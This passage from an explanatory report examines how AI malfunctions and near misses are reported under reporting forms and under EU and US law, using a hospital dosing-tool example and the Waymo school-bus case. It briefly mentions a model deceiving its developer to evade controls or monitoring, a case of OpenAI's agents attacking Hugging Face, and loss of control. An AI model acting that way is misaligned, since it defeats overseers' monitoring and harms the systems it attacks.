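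Developers of general-purpose models told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues much the same thing (*FLARE-AI*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude, for instance, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Most reporting forms either have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

Only someone who knows the task can fill in the expected output, because 80 mg every eight hours may look like an ordinary dose to an engineer. The pharmacist cites the protocol so that the company can check her reasoning with another pharmacist. Under frequency, she gives both the number of orders she checked and the number that were wrong, since three errors in 44 orders is a much higher rate than three in 4,000. For a system that generates text, she would also say how many times she had tried the same input.

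An inspector can report a failure before she knows everything about it. The template that Sidhu and colleagues propose lets people mark dates and figures as known, estimated or unknown, and label each report as initial, follow-up or final. It also records the system's observable behaviour separately from any suspected cause, so a wrong guess about the cause does less damage. But it requires the reporter's first name and surname, which would discourage some inspectors from reporting.

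Other templates differ in how much they require about the system. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's template focuses on identifiers such as a serial number and software version, while CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes including technical documents such as model cards (developers' summaries of a model's design and tests). A pharmacist can copy a version number from a screen but will rarely have the technical documents.

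The pharmacist has replaced the patients' names and hospital numbers with letters and given their ages as ranges, because the report must not identify them once it leaves the hospital. The safety officer keeps the list that matches letters to patients, so the company can ask about patient A without learning who that is. In a small hospital, an unusual combination of age, weight and illness can still identify a patient, so a made-up test patient is safer. For this fault, the test patient's kidney result would have to be entered through the laboratory system.

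### Twelve reporting systems and one common form

Inspectors also need somewhere to send their reports. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Four take reports for a single developer (two for OpenAI, one each for Anthropic and Google). The rest belong to security organisations, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, or to bodies that collect cases from many companies, such as the AI Incident Database. Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including developers, universities, incident databases and firms that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws.

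They identified five problems. Many AI researchers did not know that the reporting channels existed, or could not tell how each one handled anonymity and publication. The channels often did not make clear which flaws they accepted, and they sorted flaws and harms into incompatible categories. The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53 and often left out details that developers need. The team found little evidence that developers publish reports or share them with competitors, so a person who finds a flaw in several companies' models has to fill in a form for each. Finally, few systems had guidance on material such as child sexual abuse images, where sending the evidence can itself be a crime.

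| Form | What it accepts | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Security vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Security vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center | Security vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | 15 | 53 | No |
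| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities, incidents | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| OECD framework | Hazards, vulnerabilities, incidents | 7 | 29 | No |
| FLARE-AI | Hazards, vulnerabilities, incidents | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Of the 12 existing systems, only the three marked "Yes" allow anonymity. The pharmacist would have trouble even if she gave her name. Her tool has no security hole and has not yet hurt anyone, and only five of the 12 systems accept reports of hazards. None of those five can change a dosing tool or order a hospital to stop using it.

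In response, Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a free, open-source form with eight steps. The first step is three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the ordinary process and brings up guidance on which authorities to contact. The other two answers determine which of four forms the person fills in: real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. The pharmacist would answer no to all three questions and get the hazard form.

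She would then name the system and could leave her contact details. Later she would choose the kinds of harm, describe the flaw and attach evidence. She would rate the severity for individuals and for society separately, because academics had pointed out that a flaw can look minor for each person and still be serious across millions. Only six fields are compulsory. At the last step she could download the report or send it to several recipients at once, from a list the software suggests based on her answers. Naming a model adds its developer to the list, for example, and reporting a security flaw adds CERT. The software converts the report into each recipient's format and keeps no central copy.

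When the paper appeared in 2026, FLARE-AI was an online demonstration, and several organisations that had advised the team had promised to connect to it. The paper gives no count of real reports and leaves to future research whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. The form also does not produce the official submissions that regulators require.

The form would suit a domain expert only moderately well. It has plain labels, pop-up definitions and an "unknown" option for people who cannot identify the model. But none of the 32 organisations was a hospital, a welfare office or a school district, and the people who tried out the form on real flaws were security researchers and red-teamers. Its categories of flaw come from OWASP, a software security organisation. Academics asked the team to add a field for the behaviour the user had expected, which a pharmacist could fill in best.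 The recipients are mostly developers of general-purpose models and security bodies, so the maker of a dosing tool might well be missing. A hospital would do better to create its own form, borrowing the short compulsory core and the "unknown" option and adding fields for the expected output and the access route.

Developers' published safety policies show the same leaning towards security. Sidhu and colleagues examined the policies of 11 companies and found that eight explicitly mentioned bug bounties and six explicitly mentioned channels for reporting problems.

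### Recording harm that has not happened yet

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out the OECD's framework, which is meant for governments and covers both incidents and hazards. They began with 88 possible criteria from four sources: an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, a portal for product recalls, and the OECD's own monitor of AI incidents in the news. They kept the 29 that appeared in at least three of the sources or added something essential.

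Seven of the OECD framework's 29 criteria are mandatory. *From deepfake scams to biased AI* names four of them as a description of the incident, the type of harm, its severity, and the connection between the AI system and the incident. A ministry could use those four to compare dosing errors in two countries, but an engineer could not use them to reproduce either error. Even among the original 88 criteria, 17 concerned the harm and only five concerned the system's task and output. This emphasis is reasonable for a framework meant to inform policy, and Perset and colleagues state that the framework contains no specific guidance on corrective action.

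The monitor also drew its cases from news media, which would be unlikely to cover a wrong dose that a pharmacist caught in time. The OECD planned to open the monitor to submissions. When Longpre and colleagues checked in July 2025, the framework had no public form yet, though some countries, including the Netherlands, were using it to share information internally.

The AI Incident Database has a separate category, the "issue", for an alleged harm by an AI system "that has yet to occur or be detected". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed and defined this category in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, after a backlog had built up of reports that did not qualify as incidents. At least nine of these reports concerned facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints, where the editors knew of no case in which the system had misidentified a Palestinian. The proposal followed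 the practice in computer security, where experts record a known weakness without waiting for an attack. McGregor and colleagues also expected that countries might one day punish people for not disclosing incidents. A lower category would let people disclose a problem before anyone had settled whether it was an incident.

Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) write in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that issues are often "incidents waiting to happen", and they plan to align the category with the OECD's hazards. The dosing tool was an issue from the day the laboratory renamed the field. The three orders were near misses, which the database counts as incidents. McGregor and colleagues would record them as one incident with two "variants", their term for repeats with the same cause, the same system and similar harm. An entry like this could warn other hospitals,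 but somebody would still have to get the tool fixed.

### The order of escalation

An inspector normally reports first to whoever can stop the danger soonest, and then more widely if that person can't or won't act or if people elsewhere may be in danger. If a law names a recipient or sets a deadline, that requirement takes priority.

The supervisor can usually act fastest. The head of pharmacy, for example, can restrict the tool the same afternoon, and she only needs to know which patients are at risk and what to do instead. If the supervisor chose the tool and dismisses complaints about it, the inspector can skip reporting to the supervisor.

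The deployer's safety office is the second recipient. The medication safety officer can find out whether other wards have seen the same thing, preserve the records before an update changes them, and work out what the hospital's contract and the law require. A report from her office is also harder for a company to ignore than an email from one pharmacist. The developer is third, because only the developer can repair the software and look up who else uses it. It is the only recipient that needs the whole table, and the safety officer should give it a deadline to reply.

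An authority can demand records that the company would rather withhold, warn every hospital at once, or recall the product. Not every public body that collects reports has these powers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, distinguishes systems run by regulators from those run by other government agencies. Staff may speak more freely to an agency that cannot punish anyone, but that agency also cannot order a recall.

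The public should usually be told last, because nobody can take back a public accusation that turns out to be wrong. Going public earlier makes sense if people could use the information to protect themselves and the other recipients have failed to act. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes how people now either email the developer about a flaw and hear nothing more, or denounce it on social media, and how neither ensures a repair. The researchers it describes propose a coordination centre that would pass reports to every affected developer and track what each one does.

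### When to go to the authority at once

Some failures are too dangerous to take through these steps one at a time. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) addresses a larger version of this problem, which is deciding when an AI incident in one country calls for an international response. Its flowchart has eight criteria, including whether AI was a cause, whether earlier incidents share the same root cause, how severe the harm is, whether it can spread across borders, and whether a near miss has exposed a weakness that other systems share. The result is to escalate the case, discard it, or send an alert.

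The team tried its criteria on ten cases and got five escalations, two alerts and three discards. One alert concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers had got into an exposed database in under three minutes and found 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm had followed, but an attacker could have done a great deal of harm. Ten cases are too few to show how often the criteria fail, and the team made the judgment calls itself.

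The pharmacist's three orders would produce an alert at most. But Gomez and colleagues also give three conditions that together justify escalating before any harm: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. The World Health Organization's rules follow a similar logic, since countries must notify it of a single case of smallpox. For one inspector, the conditions can be somewhat looser, because a letter to a national regulator costs far less than an international response. An inspector should go to the authority at once if the possible harm is severe and hard to reverse, and at least one of these is also true:

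- The system is still running, and nobody at the deployer can or will stop it.
- Other sites probably have the same fault.
- Earlier cases had the same cause, even if each looked minor.
- The developer or the deployer knows about the danger and is keeping it quiet.

Whether harm is reversible depends on what one is trying to restore. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four tests: containing the damage, regaining control, repairing the technology and restoring society. A patient who has lost their hearing will not regain it when an update repairs the dosing tool.

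Small cases with a common cause deserve special care because each alone will seem too trivial to report. If a welfare tool underpays 10,000 families by €5 a week, they lose €50,000 a week in total, but a caseworker handling one case sees only a €5 mistake. EU rules on digital resilience require financial firms to add up incidents with the same root cause. Gomez and colleagues found no working equivalent in the EU's AI Act or in California's law on frontier models, both of which assess incidents one by one.

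By these criteria, the pharmacist should report her case to the regulator. Permanent hearing loss is severe, and although her hospital has restricted the tool, she doesn't know what is happening at other hospitals. The company's later findings would support that decision, because any copy of the software could fail in the same way if a laboratory renamed its field. A transport clerk whose planning tool makes a bus five minutes late can leave the matter to her supervisor and the developer.

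### Developer first, or both together

The best argument for telling the developer first is that it can act without an investigation. It may already know about the fault and have an update ready. It can also screen out false alarms, which may make up most of an inspector's unchecked flags. Sidhu and colleagues point out that broader reporting duties can overburden authorities, especially if staff have to read every report.

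Computer security researchers customarily tell the developer about a weakness privately before making it public, so that attackers do not learn of it before it is fixed. This reason is a weak one for a dosing error, because hardly anyone could profit from the error and a confidential report to a regulator does not make it public.

The first reason to tell both is that the developer may not want to share the report. Gomez and colleagues argue that for most types of AI incident, almost no one but the developer can see a hazard before it does harm, and that developers have the least incentive to report it. The dosing tool is different in that the ward saw the hazard and the company did not. But if the pharmacist tells only the company, the company alone decides whether other hospitals hear about the fault. A regulator that receives three cases from each of five hospitals can also see a pattern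 that each hospital might dismiss as bad luck. Longpre and colleagues cite research in which disclosure by outsiders made software companies repair security flaws much faster, though this may not hold for medical tools.

False alarms are mostly a worry with reports that no second reviewer has checked, so an unconfirmed suspicion should stay with the hospital and the developer. A confirmed fault should go to the developer and the authority on the same day if it could cause severe, irreversible harm at other sites. If it is less dangerous, it can go to the developer first and to the authority a few weeks later.

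The pharmacist and the safety officer can send both recipients the same table. They should add two sentences at the top of the regulator's copy, saying that patients with severe kidney disease may lose their hearing if staff follow the tool's suggestions, and that other hospitals may be using the tool.

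## When must a malfunction be reported before anyone is hurt?

The pharmacist and the safety officer wrote to the regulator because they thought it was right. Whether the law requires such a report depends on what triggers the duty to report. Some duties apply only after harm, such as a death or a crash, and others apply after a near miss. A duty triggered by a risk applies even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

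The three wrong doses were near misses, so a law that requires reports only after someone is harmed doesn't cover them. Medical device law in both the EU and the US does cover them, but the duty to report falls on the company that made the tool and mostly not on the hospital. The table compares the main rules. Days are calendar days unless marked as working days.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Trigger | Deadline | Starts with |
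|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority | Incident or malfunction that led to a listed harm | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Provider of a high-risk system | The same authority | Provider learns that the system presents a risk | Immediately | Risk |
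| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer of a high-risk system | Provider or distributor, and the authority | Reason to think that normal use may present a risk | Without undue delay | Risk |
| EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 87 | Manufacturer | National device authority | Malfunction that led, might have led or might lead to death or serious illness | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious illness; 2 for a public health threat | Near miss |
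| US device rule, 21 CFR Part 803 | Manufacturer | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | 30 days; 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection | Near miss |
| US device rule, 21 CFR Part 803 | Hospital | Manufacturer, and the FDA for a death | Death or serious injury that the device may have helped to cause | 10 working days | Harm |
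| US Standing General Order | Makers and operators of automated vehicles | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Crash | 5 days if severe; monthly for some others | Harm |
| US vehicle defect rule, 49 CFR Part 573 | Vehicle manufacturer | NHTSA | Manufacturer finds a safety defect | 5 working days | Risk |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Harm, with one exception |
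| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Frontier developer | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | Harm, with one exception |
| US nuclear rule, 10 CFR Part 21 | Plant owners, builders and suppliers | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Defect that could create a substantial safety hazard | 60 days to evaluate, then days to notify | Risk |

### Harm and risk in the EU AI Act

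The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, is strictest about high-risk systems, which include AI in products such as medical devices and AI for listed uses such as recruitment or decisions on public benefits. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, gives the current definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49): an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

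A breach of rights need not injure anyone. If a welfare office rejects valid claims because its tool scores people with foreign names as suspicious, the discrimination itself can be the serious incident. The other three results require that someone or something has already been harmed.

The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the time limits in the law as it has stood since July 2026. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so, and always within the number of days in the table. "Where applicable", the clock starts when the deployer learns of the incident, so a hospital that delays telling the provider may leave it less time to report. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause,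 for example by patching a dosing tool after a death.

Article 73 probably does not create a separate duty to report a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law across several countries, before it has led to a serious incident. The definition includes breaches that are only "likely to harm" people, but the two-day limit, which also covers widespread infringements, sets a faster deadline for the report on a serious incident.

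The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) nevertheless describes the duty as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. It defines malfunctions broadly. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, a law firm's summary, they include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour. The wrong antibiotic doses would qualify, but they would become a serious incident only once a patient lost their hearing, so the warning would be early only for later patients. Article 73 would not cover even the hearing loss, because the dosing tool is a medical device, and for medical devices the article applies only to breaches of fundamental rights and leaves injuries to the device rules.

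The Act's other reporting duties apply when an AI system presents a risk. The European Commission's *Article 79* page defines this by reference to EU product safety law, under which a product presents a risk if it could harm people more than is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose. The AI Act applies that test to health, safety and fundamental rights. A tool that repeatedly suggests toxic doses for kidney patients would meet the test even if no one had been injured.

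The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duty in Article 26(5). If a hospital has reason to consider that using the system according to its instructions may present such a risk, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use of the system. The pharmacist's hospital only restricted its tool to patients with healthy kidneys, and it is unclear whether that counts as suspending use. A hospital that expects to lose the whole tool may also be slow to conclude that the tool may present such a risk.

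The company might also object that the hospital caused the fault by renaming a data field, since a deployer that controls the input data must ensure that the data is relevant. That argument seems weak because laboratories rename fields all the time, and the danger came from software that took an empty field to mean the patient's kidneys were healthy.

The duty in Article 20 begins once the company knows of the risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, the company must immediately investigate the causes, "in collaboration with the reporting deployer, where applicable", and inform the authority. The hospital's staff would therefore have a place in the investigation, which they lack under most of the other rules in the table.

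Under Article 79, if the authority has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk, it must check whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. A letter from a pharmacist could supply that reason. Anyone may also complain to the authority about a suspected breach of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts only complaints about systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises exclusively, mainly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A complaint about a hospital's dosing tool would therefore normally go to the national authority.

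### What Article 14 expects of human overseers

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance"
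- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 comes close to describing the pharmacist's work, but it places the duty on the company that built the tool. An overseer does not break Article 14 by missing a wrong dose. She also has no duty under it to tell anyone if she notices one, because the duty to report belongs to her employer under Article 26(5).

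Under Article 26(2), her employer, as the deployer, must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. A hospital would not meet this requirement if it gave the job to a technician who couldn't question a dose, or to a pharmacist whom no one would listen to.

Article 14 could help inspectors most by changing what screens show. A pharmacist who can't see the kidney value behind each dose could hardly monitor the tool for this kind of dysfunction, so a regulator could reasonably find that the design falls short of Article 14.

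### What the 2026 Omnibus postponed

In July 2026 the EU changed the Act's timetable through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the new dates.

| Provisions | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Articles 73 and 79 | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 14, 20 and 26, and the high-risk classification, for listed uses such as welfare | 2 December 2027 |
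| The same provisions for AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Last date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply | 2 August 2030 |

Article 73 applies now, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page confirms, but only to high-risk systems. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet, because the Omnibus postponed them too, as Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* notes. One could argue that a welfare tool already matches the Act's list, so its provider should report serious incidents today.

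Under the transitional rule in Article 111(2), however, the Act applies to a high-risk system that is on the market before the new dates only if its design changes significantly after them. That covers every system now in use. So in October 2026 the duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems probably applies to no one, and the dosing tool could stay outside the Act for years if its maker doesn't change its design significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

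The Commission had until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on Article 73. It published a draft that September and invited comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*). In May 2026 the Commission was still offering the draft, and no final version seems to have appeared since. Companies can use the draft to prepare, but it may still change.

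Under the Act, only developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must currently report serious incidents, and they report to the AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives the deadlines as 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A security breach can therefore require a report before anyone is injured, but a wrong answer that a user catches does not. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

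### How device law treats a malfunction that hurt no one

US device law comes closest to covering the pharmacist's case. Under 21 CFR Part 803, a device malfunctions when it fails to meet its performance specifications, which include every claim on the label, or otherwise fails to perform as intended. The manufacturer must report a malfunction to the FDA if a recurrence, in that device or a similar one it sells, would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury.

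The dosing tool's failure to adjust for kidney function counts as a malfunction here too. The company must then assume that the failure happens again, whatever happened the first time, and judge whether that would be likely to cause a serious injury. Serious injury includes permanent impairment of a body function, so hearing loss from repeated doses would qualify.

The company could reply that an injury is unlikely because a pharmacist checks every order. That might be true on weekdays, but in this hospital a nurse may give a weekend dose before anyone checks it. FDA guidance for manufacturers treats a malfunction as reportable when the chance of death or serious injury from a recurrence is "not remote". The company may leave a malfunction unreported if someone qualified to make a medical judgment, such as a doctor or a nurse, reasonably concludes that a recurrence would not be likely to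 cause such harm. That person will probably never have seen the ward, so the pharmacist's line about weekends could determine whether the company has to report the malfunction.

If her report reached the company on 6 March, the company would have until 5 April to report to the FDA. It would have only five working days if it had to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

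The hospital's duty is much narrower. It must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but it does not have to report malfunctions. It has ten working days to report a death or serious injury, starting when its medical staff, including pharmacists, learn of the event. The company must report a malfunction once it knows of one, but the people who know first have no duty to tell the manufacturer.

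Some software is also exempt from the rule because it is not legally a device. Congress excluded certain tools that support a professional's decisions if the professional can independently review the basis for their recommendations. The maker of a dosing tool that showed its full calculation might claim this exclusion, but the claim would be weaker if the tool hid the kidney value it had used.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has a lower threshold. It defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other failing that directly or indirectly "led, might have led or might lead" to death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat. "Might have led" covers the three corrected orders. "Might lead" would cover the tool's handling of empty fields even if an engineer had found the fault before it produced a wrong dose for a patient. EU guidance on the older device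 directives said that a patient's escape from harm through luck or staff intervention did not excuse the manufacturer from reporting.

"Might" is also weaker than "likely". If a fault would injure one patient in 10,000, a US manufacturer could argue that the chance of injury is remote, but an EU manufacturer would struggle to argue that the fault could not lead to one. In the pharmacist's case both rules require a report, but the EU deadline is earlier, falling on 21 March, 15 days after 6 March.

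The EU regulation separately requires manufacturers to report trends in lesser faults. A manufacturer must tell the authorities about a statistically significant increase in non-serious incidents if the increase could significantly affect the balance between the device's benefits and risks. It must specify in advance how often it expects such incidents and how it will detect a change. If a dosing tool began to suggest slightly low doses twice as often as before, the manufacturer might have to report this even though no single dose was dangerous.

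Hospitals have no general duty to report under the EU regulation, which only requires member states to encourage health professionals and patients to do so. Some countries have stricter rules. In Germany, operators and professional users of devices must report suspected serious incidents to the federal authority.

### Cars, frontier models and nuclear plants

US vehicle law has one reporting rule for crashes and another for defects. NHTSA's Standing General Order, last amended in June 2025, requires named companies to report crashes that happen while an automated driving or advanced driver-assistance system is in use or shortly afterwards. They have five days if, for example, someone died or went to hospital or an airbag inflated. Less serious crashes of fully automated vehicles go into a monthly report if they did enough damage. The order doesn't require a report when a safety driver brakes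 in time to prevent a crash, even if this happens every day.

The defect rule requires a manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect to tell NHTSA within five working days, even if no crash has occurred. The law defines motor vehicle safety in terms of unreasonable risk of accidents. In a 1975 case about truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a vehicle component is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal use, meaning more than a trivial number. The rule's weakness is that the five days begin only when the manufacturer makes its decision. A later court held that a manufacturer cannot avoid the duty by declining to reach a conclusion, but outsiders can seldom tell when it should have reached one.

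The two state laws on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models, set a much higher bar. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage
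- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.

A developer must report one kind of malfunction even if no harm follows. This is when a model deceives the developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the state, but they don't have to.

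New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows California's law closely and applies from 1 January 2027. The main difference for reporting is that developers get 72 hours instead of 15 days. Neither law would require a report if a model gave a hospital wrong doses, even if one patient died, unless the death was part of something much larger.

Since the 1970s, the US nuclear industry has had to report defects before they cause harm. Under 10 CFR Part 21, a company that discovers a deviation in a safety-related component has 60 days to evaluate whether it could create a substantial safety hazard, which means a major reduction in the protection of the public. If the company can't finish in that time, it must send an interim report explaining why. If it finds that the deviation could create such a hazard, it must inform a responsible officer within five working days. The officer must then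 ensure that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets a first notice within two days and a written report within 30. The Commission has been revising its rules under a presidential order of May 2025, so these details may change.

Two features of Part 21 would suit AI. A supplier that cannot judge whether a deviation is dangerous must tell its customers about it, since they may know more about how they use the part. The maker of a dosing tool would often be in that position. Companies must also post the rule where staff can see it, so an engineer who finds a fault can learn that somebody has to report it.

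### One missing value in seven settings

Suppose a program fills in a normal value whenever a real one is missing. The same fault occurs three times in three days, in different places, and each time a person notices and prevents any harm.

| Setting | What happens | Must anyone report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, EU device rules | Missing kidney result; pharmacist corrects the dose | Yes, the manufacturer, within 15 days |
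| Hospital, US device rules | The same | Yes, the manufacturer, within 30 days, if a recurrence would be likely to cause serious injury. The hospital need not |
| Hospital, EU AI Act | The same | Not under Article 73. Under Articles 20 and 26(5), the company and the hospital must, but from August 2028 at the earliest |
| Welfare office, EU AI Act | Missing income figure; caseworker corrects the payment | Not under Article 73. Under Articles 20 and 26(5), from December 2027 at the earliest, if the fault presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights |
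| Car on a US road | Missing distance reading; driver brakes | Not under the crash order. Yes under the defect rule, once the manufacturer finds a safety defect |
| Frontier model, California or New York | Missing figure in a long calculation; user spots it | No |
| US nuclear plant | Missing temperature; operator checks another gauge | Yes, if the defect could create a substantial safety hazard |

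Whether a malfunction must be reported before anyone is hurt depends more on the type of product than on the danger. A welfare tool that wrongly cuts off a family's income can do as much damage as many medical devices, yet no rule in the table currently requires anyone to report a near miss with it. Even if the caseworker had not caught the error, it is doubtful that anyone would have had to report it, because an ordinary underpayment might not breach any EU rule that protects fundamental rights. It probably would if it mainly affected foreign claimants.

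Most of these duties also depend on information that nobody was required to pass on. The device manufacturer learns of the fault from the hospital, and the carmaker may learn of it from a driver's complaint. German device law and EU aviation law are exceptions. Under Regulation 376/2014, pilots, air traffic controllers, aircraft engineers and some others must personally report listed events that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety, normally within 72 hours. A pilot who corrects a dangerous fault in time still has to report it.

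### Should near misses trigger a duty?

The main argument for wider triggers is that whether a fault hurts anyone often depends on luck. If staff catch 99 of every 100 wrong doses, an authority that receives reports only after harm will learn of only the one that reaches a patient. Requiring reports of near misses too could give it dozens of earlier cases with the same cause, enough to see a pattern and perhaps prevent the injury.

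Some harms also build up from events that are too small to report alone. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft guidance on Article 73 assumes a single system and a single occurrence. They point to Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without any explicit agreement. A driver who paid a few cents too much would have had nothing to report, and perhaps no single algorithm malfunctioned. A near-miss trigger would help only partly, because somebody would still have to add up the small events.

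The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public documents and found relatively stable arrangements for incident reporting and near-miss sharing in fewer than 30% of them. The assessment covers frontier AI, so a country could have a good reporting system for medical devices and still do badly.

Critics object that authorities would receive more reports than they could handle. The inspector in the earlier example raised 575 flags on 10,000 outputs. If 1,000 hospitals each had to report that many, the authority would receive 575,000 reports about one product, and 495,000 would be false alarms. Reading them at ten minutes each would take about 60 people a year. The few dangerous faults would be hard to find among them, and companies that feared being penalized for failing to report would probably report even more.

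This is a strong objection to reporting every suspicion, but none of the existing near-miss rules requires that. The US malfunction rule excludes faults that would be unlikely to cause serious injury if they recurred. Part 21 requires a deviation to be evaluated before the authority is notified. Since 2018 the FDA has also let manufacturers of many devices send some malfunction reports as quarterly summaries, so they needn't file a new form each time a known fault recurs. Even so, the FDA receives over two million device reports a year, including those on deaths and injuries, so a wider duty for AI would need money and staff as well as a careful definition.

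Most of these rules rely on the company that sells the product to apply the filters. The company can honestly misjudge how often a nurse works without a pharmacist. It can also find reasons to think that an injury is unlikely. Sending every near miss straight to the authority would remove that discretion, but the authority would again be flooded with reports.

A better arrangement would split the duty between deployers and developers. Hospitals and other deployers would have to tell the developer about any confirmed malfunction that could cause serious harm if it recurred, which would close the gap in US device law. The developer would have to send the authority one report for each cause, with the number of cases and, if it judged the danger to be remote, its reasons. For the renamed laboratory field, the developer would file one report covering the three orders from this hospital and any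 found by other hospitals. Deployers could copy the authority in when they thought the developer was playing down a fault.

Article 26(5) of the AI Act will go further by requiring the deployer to report to the authority at once and stop using the system. That is reasonable for a fault that could deafen a patient. For smaller risks, having to suspend the system could discourage deployers from reporting. The Commission could reduce this problem by clarifying that a hospital needs to suspend only the dangerous use.

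## What has happened to reports made before serious harm?

In the autumn of 2025, the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) in Texas found that driverless taxis were passing its school buses while children got on and off. The taxis belong to Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary that is both developer and deployer, because it builds the driving software and owns the cars. The district could film the cars, fine the company and complain, but it could not take the cars off the road. The US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, has published part of the correspondence, so outsiders can follow the district's reports almost day by day.

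### How the district found the violations

Drivers in the US must stop and wait when a school bus flashes its red lights and swings out a small stop sign to pick up or drop off children. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board stopped for such a bus in Atlanta, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened its investigation on 17 October, cites a media report as its source. The file contained only that incident and no complaints from the public. But Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

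The Atlanta incident prompted Austin ISD to review its own footage. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass illegally. The cameras recorded Waymo cars passing illegally 19 times between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

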